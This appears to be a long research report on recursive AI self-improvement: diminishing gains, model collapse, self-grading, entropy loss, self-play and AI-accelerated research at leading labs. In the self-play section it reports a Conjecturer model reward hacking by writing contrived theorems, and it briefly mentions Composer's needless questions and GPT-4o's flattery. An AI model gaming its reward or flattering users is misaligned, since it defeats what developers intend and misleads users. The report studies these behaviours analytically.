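questions for each version. If these were coding tasks like those in the Qwen3-235B run, where 192 chips finished 1.95 usable rollouts a second, testing the new version would take 55 minutes. A training step in that run took less than 5. The test would use about 175 GPU-hours, or $600 to $1,200 at July's advertised prices, to check one ability. Giving both versions the same questions reduces the number needed, but a general model has hundreds of abilities worth checking.

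Testing more abilities also produces more false alarms. At the usual 5 percent significance level, two or three out of every 100 undamaged abilities will appear to have dropped. With almost five updates a day, testing 100 abilities after each update would produce about a dozen false alarms daily. A stricter threshold would remove most of them but would also miss more real losses.

Slow damage is even harder to catch. If each update lowers an ability by 0.1 points, detecting one update's effect would take 2.56 million questions. After 50 updates, or about ten days of five-hour cycles, the loss would be 5 points, which about 1,000 questions would reveal. But the developer would have to compare the new version with one from ten days earlier, because a test of that size would miss the decline from one version to the next.

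A small set of tests can partly replace a larger one, because old abilities often get worse together. Joshi and colleagues measured nine kinds of ability and found that three of them (general knowledge, mathematics and refusing harmful requests) led them to the same training settings as all nine. Developers can therefore choose settings with less testing, but passing these tests doesn't show that a particular update is safe. Tests can miss damage they don't measure, as they missed GPT-4o's flattery.

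Tests with fixed answer options are quick to run, but they may be the least sensitive to forgetting. Joshi and colleagues found that scores on these tests stayed fairly stable, while most of the losses were in tasks where the model had to write code, solve mathematics problems or follow detailed instructions. They also looked for warning signs during training. Neither how far the weights had moved nor how the error on the new task changed distinguished the runs that caused severe forgetting from the ones that didn't.

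## Whether gains continue over many cycles

A model can keep all its old abilities and still stop improving, because each update may add less than the one before. Few of the loops described so far ran long enough to show whether this happens. The model that rewrote its own weights, for example, began every session from the same base version, so its gains could not accumulate.

### How shrinking gains add up

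Suppose the first cycle adds g points and each later cycle adds r times as much as the one before it. After n cycles, the total gain is

g (1 − r<sup>n</sup>) / (1 − r)

With g = 0.1 and r = 0.99, the total gain approaches a limit of 0.1/0.01 = 10 points. The model gets halfway there after 69 cycles and 90 percent of the way after about 230. At five cycles a day, getting halfway takes two weeks and getting 90 percent of the way takes about six and a half weeks. At one cycle a month, these take nearly 6 years and about 19 years. Running cycles faster doesn't change the limit, but raising r from 0.99 to 0.995 would double it to 20 points.

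Gains can also shrink without any ceiling. If cycle n adds 0.1/n points, the total grows for ever, but extremely slowly.

| Cycles | Total if every gain is 0.1 | Total if each gain is 99% of the last | Total if cycle n adds 0.1/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 6.3 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 100.0 | 10.0 | 0.75 |

After 1,000 cycles, the loop with no ceiling is far behind the one with a ceiling of 10. How fast the gains shrink matters more to a developer with a deadline than whether they ever stop.

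Short experiments can't show whether gains will continue. After ten cycles, the loop with steady gains is only 0.04 points ahead of the one heading for a ceiling. By the rule of thumb used earlier for A/B tests, detecting that difference at a success rate of around 80 percent would take about 13 million test questions for each version.

### Training on a model's own output

In the worst case, later cycles undo the gains from earlier ones. This can happen through model collapse, a gradual loss of quality and variety when each version of a model trains on the previous version's output and nothing separates good output from bad.

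Part of the loss comes from chance. Suppose a model gives a rare but correct kind of answer 1 percent of the time, and the next version trains on 100 of its answers. There is a 37 percent chance (0.99<sup>100</sup>) that none of them is the rare kind. If so, neither the next version nor any later one has an example of it to learn from.

Large training sets make such accidents less likely, but the way developers generate text can have the same effect much faster. They often lower a setting called temperature, which makes likely tokens likelier. At a temperature of 0.7, probabilities of 90 and 10 percent for two tokens become roughly 96 and 4. If the next version learns those new probabilities and generates text at the same temperature, they become 99 and 1, so an answer that depended on the less likely token has almost disappeared after two rounds.

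*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments by Bertrand and colleagues (2023) and Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) in which this kind of self-training made models worse. Keeping real data in the training set counters the drift. If half of every training set comes from the original data, a lost answer reappears in the next round, and any random drift in its frequency shrinks by half each round. Replay serves this purpose in the web-page experiments described earlier.

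The other remedy is to filter the output with a reliable verifier, which Song and colleagues describe as one of the most effective remedies. Most loops in this report have a verifier, such as a test suite, so outright collapse is unlikely in them. But a verifier only removes wrong answers and can't restore right ones that the model no longer writes, so the output can become less varied even if accuracy doesn't fall.

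### When the model grades itself

Many tasks have no test suite, and a loop could then ask the model to judge its own answers. This works only as far as the model is better at recognising a good answer than at producing one. Song and colleagues turn the idea into a quantity that they can measure. Let J(f) be the average score of a model f, and let a verifier g give each answer y to question x a score s<sub>g</sub>(x, y). Filtering changes the probabilities of the answers to

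f<sub>g</sub>(y | x) ∝ f(y | x) w(s<sub>g</sub>(x, y))

where w might be 1 for scores above a threshold and 0 for the rest. The generation-verification gap is the improvement from filtering:

gap(f, g) = J(f<sub>g</sub>) − J(f)

In self-improvement, f and g are the same model. The next version trains on the filtered answers, and its score rises by at least

gap(f, g) − ε

where ε is the error in how well it learns to imitate them.

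For example, suppose a model answers 60 percent of questions correctly, and approves 90 percent of its right answers and 40 percent of its wrong ones. Of the answers it approves, 0.54/(0.54 + 0.16), or 77 percent, are right, so the gap between the accuracy of its approved answers and that of all its answers is 17 points. If it approved right and wrong answers equally often, the gap would be zero and repeating the cycle would not help.

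When a model retrains on answers that pass its own check, the second cycle is harder than the first because the wrong answers that remain are the ones it approved. If it approves the same mistakes every time, everything it now writes passes the check, and the answers it keeps are no more accurate than the answers it generates.

Song and colleagues had Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters answer school mathematics questions, judge the answers and retrain on the ones they approved. The gap in accuracy between the approved answers and all the answers shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every model size. When the 7-billion-parameter model graded answers by the probability it assigned to the word "Correct", instead of reasoning first, the gap almost vanished after one round. Some of the first-round gain in the smaller models came from better formatting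 of the final answer.

The gap depends heavily on the task. Qwen-2 models had almost no gap on trivia questions. The largest answered 41 percent correctly, and filtering added 0.3 points, because a model that hasn't learned a fact can't check it either. On small sudoku puzzles, where checking a solution is much easier than finding one, filtering nearly tripled the largest model's accuracy, from 8.8 to 25.8 percent. The 7-billion-parameter model gained nothing, apparently because even following the rules of a check takes some reasoning ability.

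These are old models that wrote at most 512 tokens and judged each answer only once. With a suitable method of judging, the gap as a share of the possible improvement grew with pretraining compute, so current models can probably get further. Combining different checks also widened the gap. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model, three checks gave gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points separately, and 3.7 points when an answer had to pass all three. However, when Song and colleagues paired different models, the gap shrank as the generator got better, because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot. The gap will therefore run out if a loop improves its generator faster than its verifier.

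An external judge can have the same problem if nobody updates it. In the training experiments, the uncorrected surrogate ended up performing worse than chance. Tests, proof checkers and laboratory measurements add new information in every cycle.

### Loss of variety

Even a perfect verifier can reward only what the model writes. Entropy is a standard measure of how varied that is. For the choice of the next token it is

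H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, while probabilities of 99 and 1 percent give 0.06. Reinforcement learning tends to lower it. Each success makes the model's choices more likely at the expense of the alternatives, including good ones that it didn't happen to try.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, consistently saw entropy drop sharply early in training when nothing was done to preserve it, and performance levelled off with it. They fitted the relationship

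R = −a e<sup>H</sup> + b

where R is performance and a and b are constants. Since entropy can't fall below zero, R can't rise above b − a. With made-up values of a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, the model scores 0.26 at an entropy of 1, 0.47 at 0.5 and 0.60 at zero. The first half of its entropy buys more than 60 percent of the total gain, and once the entropy has gone, more training buys nothing.

This limit comes from the training method more than from the model. According to verl's *Recipe*, a guide from a library of training software, two methods designed to preserve entropy beat GRPO by an average of 2.0 percent on a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4 percent on a 32-billion-parameter one. Developers can therefore raise the limit by changing the method, and the larger model benefited more in this test.

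Low entropy may also weaken self-grading. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) links a severe fall in entropy to worse calibration, meaning the model's confidence becomes a poorer guide to whether its answers are right.

### Fitted ceilings

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study where reinforcement learning levels off. They describe each run with an S-shaped curve:

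R(C) = R<sub>0</sub> + (A − R<sub>0</sub>) / (1 + (C<sub>mid</sub>/C)<sup>B</sup>)

Here C is the compute used so far, R<sub>0</sub> the starting score and A the ceiling. C<sub>mid</sub> is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. With B = 2, the model has made 80 percent of its total gain at twice C<sub>mid</sub>, 94 percent at four times and 99 percent at ten times.

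The largest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 100,000 GPU-hours and 7,400 steps. A curve fitted to the model's performance on held-out problems during the first half of the run closely predicted its performance during the second half. Developers can therefore sometimes tell in advance when further cycles will stop being worth the compute.

The formula assumes a fixed model and fixed training data, and even then the ceiling depends on the method. Calculating the model's final layer with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison. Three identical runs differed by only about 0.02, so the increase was not due to chance. Allowing longer answers and using larger batches also raised the ceiling. A bigger model passed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the smaller model's reinforcement-learning compute, though it had taken more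 compute to pretrain.

Small batches and short answers did better early on and then fell behind. This is a problem for a loop that improves its own training methods, because quick tests will favour the methods that level off soonest. Karpathy's five-minute training runs have the same bias.

Some results show no ceiling. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the model's success rate on its training tasks rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, so each doubling of steps added the same number of percentage points. If going from 500 steps to 1,000 adds 3 points, the next 3 points take another 1,000 steps and the 3 after that take 2,000. The gain per step falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of steps so far, as in the last column of the table above.

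In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted a logarithmic curve and an S-curve to the first 200 steps of two training runs, where the two curves were often almost indistinguishable, and then continued the runs to step 350. The model stayed closer to the logarithmic curve when trained only on mathematics, but levelled off as the S-curve predicted when trained on both mathematics and code. Forecasts were good for mathematics and much less reliable for coding and planning.

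A developer therefore can't reliably tell from an early fit whether a ceiling exists. In both curves, each step eventually adds less than the last, and neither supports the idea that gains per cycle will stay constant or grow while the model, tasks and method stay the same.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. If it only improves reliability, the original model's abilities limit how far the whole loop can improve it.

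The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If p is the chance that one attempt at a problem succeeds, then

pass@k = average over problems of 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

Suppose a base model has a 2 percent chance of solving each problem in a set. Its pass@1 is 2 percent, and its pass@256 is 99 percent. After training, it has a 60 percent chance of solving each problem in one half of the set and no chance of solving the rest. Training has raised its pass@1 to 30 percent but lowered its pass@256 to 50 percent.

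Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version. In a separate run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell steadily, so more training made the trade-off worse.

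Lucky guesses probably do not explain the base model's results. A mathematics model can reach the right number by bad reasoning, but Yue and colleagues read the answers to the hardest problems in one set and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 that the base model had solved. The coding results were similar, and a guess is very unlikely to pass a program's unit tests. The trained model's lower entropy was only part of the explanation. Raising its temperature until its entropy matched the base model's helped a little, but the base model still solved more problems.

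In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested which tokens account for the improvement. They had a 4-billion-parameter base model answer 120 competition problems, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This replaced about 4 percent of tokens and recovered 90.5 percent of the gain from training. Forcing the base model to begin its answers with "Alright" recovered 35 percent on its own.

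This supports the view that the base model already had most of the necessary skill. The missing part still isn't trivial, because every replaced token changes what the model writes next. The answers became nearly twice as long, and Zhang and colleagues couldn't get the same benefit by using fixed rules to insert words such as "Wait". The mixed model also solved 67.5 percent of the problems in 256 attempts, compared with 61.4 percent for the trained model, so a model can have most of the accuracy without losing as much variety.

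Larger training efforts have had different results. Cursor reports that Composer 2's average performance rose throughout reinforcement learning, along with its best-of-K performance, which counts only the best of several attempts. Meta likewise reports that Muse Spark's pass@1 and pass@16 rose together. Cursor interprets its result as the model reaching more correct solutions instead of just favouring the ones it already had. It never trained on the same task twice, which may have helped, since repeated practice on a fixed set of tasks encourages a model to settle on one solution.

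These reports conflict with Yue and colleagues less than they seem to. In many of the earlier tests, the base model overtook the trained model only after far more than 16 attempts, so Muse Spark could show the same reversal at 256. Pass@16 still matters for a loop that makes 16 attempts per problem, because training gains nothing from a problem when every attempt fails. Pass@16 is the share of problems with at least one success to reinforce, and while it is still rising, the loop has more problems to learn from.

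Experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that whether gains continue depends on the task. After training on mathematics, Qwen3-14B usually had a higher pass@1 and a lower pass@1024 on mathematics tests. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and pass@1024 rose from 34 to 51 percent.

A model can solve more problems in 1,024 attempts without having learned anything new, because training can make it use approaches it already had more often. If a model finds a working approach once in 10,000 attempts on average, it has about a 10 percent chance of finding it in 1,024. If training raises that rate to once in 100, the model will almost certainly find it. Cheng and colleagues prove, in a simplified mathematical model, that reweighting existing strategies can widen or narrow the range of problems solved.

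They also took 16 answers to each question from each model and compared the strategies used. The trained model used fewer strategies per question, an average of 2.66 against the base model's 3.24, but 12.7 percent of its answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16. Some of these strategies are probably not new either, because a strategy that the base model uses in 5 percent of its answers has a 44 percent chance of not appearing in a sample of 16.

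The distinction between a new ability and a very rare one may not matter much in practice, since nobody can use a solution that appears once in 10,000 attempts unless a program can pick it out. Yue and colleagues' result is worrying for a loop because successes on hard problems can disappear, and later cycles would have learned from those successes.

### Models that set their own tasks

A loop also stalls when its tasks run out. In self-play, one model writes problems and another solves them, so the problems can in principle get harder as the solver improves. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes self-play systems that start with no human-written tasks, and identifies stability as the central difficulty.

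Most published runs last only a few rounds, which is too few to tell much about whether gains would continue over fifty. In tests reported in *R-Diverse* (2026), an earlier system called R-Zero raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score to 49.1 by the third round, but the score fell to 42.9 by the fifth. R-Diverse, which tries to keep the generated problems varied, reached 52.6 in the fifth round and was still improving. *Tool-R0* (2026) reports five rounds of self-play on using software tools, in which smaller models levelled off but the 3-billion-parameter model showed no sign of doing so.

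Starting with more human material helps, but perhaps not by much. In *SWE-growth* (2026), one model creates software repair tasks to train another. Training continued until scores on a separate set of tasks stopped rising. With 101 source tasks, the trained model reached 32.0 percent on SWE-bench Pro, a test of fixing real software. With 1,000 source tasks, it kept improving for more rounds but finished at only 33.3 percent. On Terminal-Bench, which covers other command-line work, it scored 16.1 percent with the larger set and 17.5 percent with the smaller one.

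In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that self-play loops stall because they produce more data without giving the model more to learn. For example, a thousand new problems that all need the same trick add little. They propose bringing in outside material and giving the model more capacity as the problems get harder.

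The longest run covered 200 rounds. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, wanted a 7-billion-parameter model to prove 3,323 mathematical theorems in Lean, a language whose software checks every proof. In each round, the Solver makes eight attempts at every theorem. For each one it has never proved, a second model, the Conjecturer, writes an easier related theorem to practise on. A third, the Guide, rates how relevant and how clearly stated the practice theorem is. All three start as the same model. The Conjecturer's reward is

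(1 − s) × q

where s is the share of attempts at the practice theorem that succeed and q is the Guide's rating. The reward is zero if every attempt fails or if the theorem is among the easiest 30 percent. A theorem that the Solver proves in two of eight attempts earns 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 with a rating of 0.8, but only 0.075 with a rating of 0.1.

The Solver proved more theorems with the Guide than without it at every point in training. Without the Guide, the Conjecturer gradually learned to write long, contrived theorems that were hard enough to earn a reward but useless as practice. This is reward hacking, like Composer's needless questions. Eventually more than 80 percent of its theorems had the form "one of these statements is true", compared with fewer than 10 percent of the originals. Bailey and colleagues think earlier experiments missed this problem because they stopped too soon. Keeping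 the Conjecturer fixed prevents the problem, but it worked less well than training the Conjecturer without the Guide, probably because the Solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem that a fixed Conjecturer could write.

With the Guide, the model kept proving new theorems, including almost a tenth of the 1,346 that ordinary reinforcement learning never proved. This comparison slightly favors self-play, because the self-play run made 8 million attempts and the ordinary run made 4 million. But the fitted curves, which are meant to correct for this, also give self-play a 7 percent higher ceiling.

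The 7-billion-parameter model proved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model did in four attempts at each. Its total counts every theorem it proved at any point in training. By the time it passed the larger model, it had made 6.3 million attempts, or about 1,900 for every theorem in the set, counting the practice ones. This is an impressive way to solve a fixed list of hard problems, but it doesn't mean the small model is a better prover in general.

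The choice of update method mattered at least as much as the Guide. Khatri and colleagues had picked CISPO as the best method for long runs, but in Bailey and colleagues' experiment it made the Solver's entropy collapse. The Solver then proved each practice theorem either every time or never, so the Conjecturer earned almost no reward and stopped learning. Self-play with CISPO had practically the same ceiling as CISPO alone.

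Even the best version had a fitted ceiling of 67.1 percent of the theorems. Without the Guide, the ceiling was 65.5 percent. The fits are uncertain by about 1.1 points, so the Guide's effect on the final result is less clear than its effect on the practice theorems. The Guide itself was never trained. Bailey and colleagues expect that harder problems will require a Guide that learns which practice theorems are useful. They suggest rewarding it for giving high ratings to practice theorems that soon led to a proof of the original theorem.

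## Retraining whole models with AI-run research

Each ceiling that Khatri and colleagues fitted applies to one model trained with one method. A developer can raise the ceiling by training a new model with a better method, and language models now do a growing share of the research that finds such methods. This loop is the slowest because each cycle produces a new model, but it can change everything about the model at once, including its size, pretraining data and rewards.

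### From an experiment to the next model

In the faster loops, the scores for a model's rollouts are used to adjust that same model's weights. In this slower loop, a model might write and run an experiment that uses a small test model to compare two ways of filtering web pages. If the better filter also works in larger tests, engineers add it to the next training run. The new model is trained using the finding, but it doesn't start from the weights of the model that made it. For very small models, autoresearch and LM2LM automate part of this process, but at the leading companies people still carry findings from experiments into training runs.

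OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) describes how researchers design an improvement, write tests for it, build the software to try it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and merge the ideas that work into a core training run. A failure at any step can hold up the whole loop. People also set the priorities and decide which ideas to scale up.

The ideas still come mostly from people too. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, although models helped to implement them. The researchers said they developed some ideas for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said Codex had identified key insights, and another said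 their own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

### How long one generation takes

In late 2026, the two leading developers each released improved models about two months apart. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22 and Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, a gap of 48 days, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Opus and Fable are different product lines, so this gap doesn't measure how long Anthropic takes to replace a model.

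Training dates are more informative. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three unreleased Anthropic models finished training in July, August–September and September–October. Training runs can overlap, so each may have taken longer than the gaps between finish dates.

Many releases don't involve a stronger base model at all. In December 2026, Kaplan, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the pretraining loss of Anthropic's models, which measures how badly the base model predicts text. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives some of the figures. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores on AECI, an index that combines many benchmarks, were 130, 133 and 140. AECI is Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI's models show the same thing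 more clearly:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Reinforcement learning took OpenAI's models from GPT-4o's score to o3's with hardly any change in the loss. GPT-4.5, which had a much better base model, gained less than half as much. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards. A developer can therefore repeat this cycle several times without redoing pretraining, its longest stage, although recent progress has come from both reinforcement learning and better base models.

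When a developer does train from scratch, the length of the run depends on the number of arithmetic operations, the number of chips and how fully the run uses them. Take a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations on 100,000 chips that can each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, about the speed of an H100 or H200. Large runs typically achieve something like 40 percent of that speed, so

training time = 10<sup>26</sup> / (100,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

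That is about 69 million GPU-hours, or $240 million to $480 million at July's advertised H200 prices.

Both numbers in the example are realistic. OpenAI trained Astra on 100,000 Blackwell GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. Those chips are roughly twice as fast as the ones in the example, so they would take about two weeks to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, many of them far fewer. The total includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A reply to the post points out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, because Kaplan said only "most".

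Post-training takes longer than its share of the operations suggests, because each update has to wait for rollouts. Composer 2's training steps took 5 to 15 minutes. At that pace, 2,000 steps would take 7 to 21 days, and extra chips would shorten this only up to a point. With a guess of two weeks for testing, the whole cycle in the example takes

29 + (7 to 21) + 14 = 50 to 64 days

Testing before a public release can take much longer. Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June, Tech Trenches reports. But this loop is complete once the company's own researchers start using the new model, which can be months before customers do.

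Anthropic has added a delay at that point. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research that makes future models more capable. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. That would lengthen the example's cycle to between 110 and 154 days, though research would slow by less because developers could keep using the previous model. To improve its security and alignment work, Anthropic also postponed its next pretraining run from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, which is longer than the 29-day run. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company can verify either delay.

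### How much faster Anthropic is moving

The best outside evidence on the speed of this loop comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, where they studied scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and surveys of employees, and conducted about 15 interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

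The main public evidence is that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other methods of analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4.

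A ratio like this depends as much on the old pace as on the new one. If a company gained 10 points a year before and gains 19 now, the ratio is 1.9. But if the 10 came from an unusually slow period and the normal pace was 13, the real acceleration is only about 1.5. METR gives this as one reason its estimate could be too high. Another is that AECI mostly covers tasks whose results are easy to check, where reinforcement learning works best. The estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates had risen further just before the assessment. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that including unreleased models had already raised the estimate from the 1.7 that Anthropic published with Haiku 5.5.

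METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. If the pace went from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and Anthropic would have reached 1.2 without it. AI would then be multiplying the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. METR considers the 80 percent figure very uncertain, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

Nearly all of this help went through human researchers. METR found that AI working alone could not yet make major contributions to the most important stages of training, although researchers saw early signs that this might soon change. Employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treats these quick replies to informal polls as very weak evidence.

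Outsiders can't check the conclusion properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. The company's wording also varied with the audience. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts Anthropic's public statement in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research with the central estimate in the private version of the same report, which was just below a twofold speed-up. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

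Anthropic also measures how much of its AI research and development its models do. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the figures in September 2026, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* explains the scale. At level 0, AI plays no part in a task. At level 4, it leads, doing most of the task from a general instruction while a person oversees it. At level 5, it works entirely alone. Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work and reached level 5 in none of it. Because Claude models supplied the ratings, the figures are weaker evidence of how much Claude contributed.

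If this 26 percent of the work once took 26 percent of the time and now takes none, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. To double the pace, Claude would also have to save a lot of time on the work that people still lead, which matches what METR heard in its interviews.

### What OpenAI's agents can finish alone

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, from November 2026, estimates that agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. The rates differ widely by type of work. Two of the figures below come from the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

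| Task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building training and test environments | 29% |
| Writing code for running models | 25% |

An experiment might require an agent to build an environment, launch a training run and monitor it. At unaided success rates of 29, 35 and 79 percent for these steps, the agent would complete all three without help about 8 percent of the time if success at each step were independent of the others. People often rescue attempts that would otherwise fail. In its September report, OpenAI found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

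These rates are rough. An AI agent judged the outcomes in the September analysis, which left out tasks with unclear results. Researchers also choose what to delegate, so the mix of tasks changes as the models improve. The figures understate progress if researchers started delegating harder problems, and overstate it if they learned to avoid tasks that agents fail at.

A survey of 101 people in OpenAI's research organisation asked what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30 percent of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its staff. If a team's output were proportional to its compute, the first answer would mean the agents multiply output by 1/0.7, or about 1.4. The same reasoning for staff gives 1/0.6, or about 1.7. Output probably rises less than proportionally with either one, which would make the multipliers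 smaller. These are rough estimates based on hypothetical choices at a different company, but they are much closer to METR's estimate than to a 12-fold gain.

OpenAI's model scores show a smaller acceleration than Anthropic's. OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of Epoch's index. That is 17 percent faster than Epoch's own estimate for the frontier, 14 points a year since late 2024, but the two figures use different versions of the index and cover different periods.

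Agents do worse on poorly specified tasks. Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main research questions of two unpublished papers. The original authors reviewed the results and rejected both. The agents proposed some impressive directions but abandoned them after trying them on poor or synthetic data. They also left more than half of their API budgets unspent. The test was limited because it covered only two papers and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions. Still, its main finding, that the agents lacked judgement, matches what OpenAI's own researchers report.

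Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasters have relied too much on benchmarks. In OpenAI's internal data, the length of task that agents complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than expected from benchmark trends. The changing mix of tasks weakens this comparison too, but the comparison is still a good reason not to assume that a doubled pace on well-specified tasks means a doubled pace on everything.

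### Whether retraining time limits the acceleration

If AI keeps speeding up research, the developer will eventually have good ideas faster than it can train models to use them. A 50-day cycle allows about seven model generations a year, however quickly the ideas arrive.

Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought examined this in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A software intelligence explosion is a period in which AI has fully automated AI research and software progress keeps accelerating. Davidson concluded that retraining would not stop the acceleration and would make it take only about 20 percent longer. The delay would be larger if progress would otherwise be extremely fast. Davidson thought an explosion was unlikely to take less than ten months, unless training runs had already become much shorter or developers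 could get large gains from post-training and from running models more efficiently.

The delay is small because better training methods can also shorten training. Suppose each generation of research makes training four times as efficient. The developer could use all of this to train a stronger model in the same 29 days. Or it could use a factor of 1.25 to shorten the run and the remaining factor of 3.2 to make the model stronger. It would give up about 16 percent of the gain, counted in doublings, and the runs would take 29 days, then 23, then 19 and so on. Even an endless series of them would add up to only

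29 / (1 − 1/1.25) = 145 days

Stages other than pretraining may not get shorter. If testing and a compulsory wait take 28 days per generation, they add 280 days over ten generations, more than twice the 129 days of pretraining. Reinforcement learning on tasks that take hours is also hard to speed up, because the model has to finish a rollout before it can learn from it. The 20 percent figure therefore looks too low for a developer that tests each generation thoroughly.

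Davidson's exception for post-training has mattered in practice, since OpenAI and Anthropic both made large gains without a better base model. Continual updating might also replace some full retraining. Training from scratch is therefore more likely to slow the loop than to stop it.

### Whether compute for experiments limits it

A shortage of chips to run experiments could be a tighter limit, because agents can write a hundred experiments in an afternoon.

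The gap between individual and company-wide speed-ups fits this explanation. Suppose AI makes part of the research process 12 times as fast and doesn't change the rest, such as waiting for experiments. If the faster part originally took 55 percent of the time, the overall speed-up is

1 / (0.45 + 0.55/12) ≈ 2

and even infinitely fast agents would raise it only to 1/0.45, or 2.2. Employees could then be right about their own tasks while the company as a whole got close to its limit.

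METR's Thomas Kwa makes a related point about code, as a personal view that some colleagues dispute. Kwa argues that if researchers' other work is a strict bottleneck, there is a limit to how much faster coding can increase the total amount of code. If researchers originally spent half their time coding and no code is wasted, the amount of code could at most double. A bigger increase would mean that the other work is also getting faster, that code can partly replace it, or that much of the extra code adds little.

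How strict the bottleneck is depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Economists often describe this with a formula such as

S = (½ C<sup>ρ</sup> + ½ L<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>

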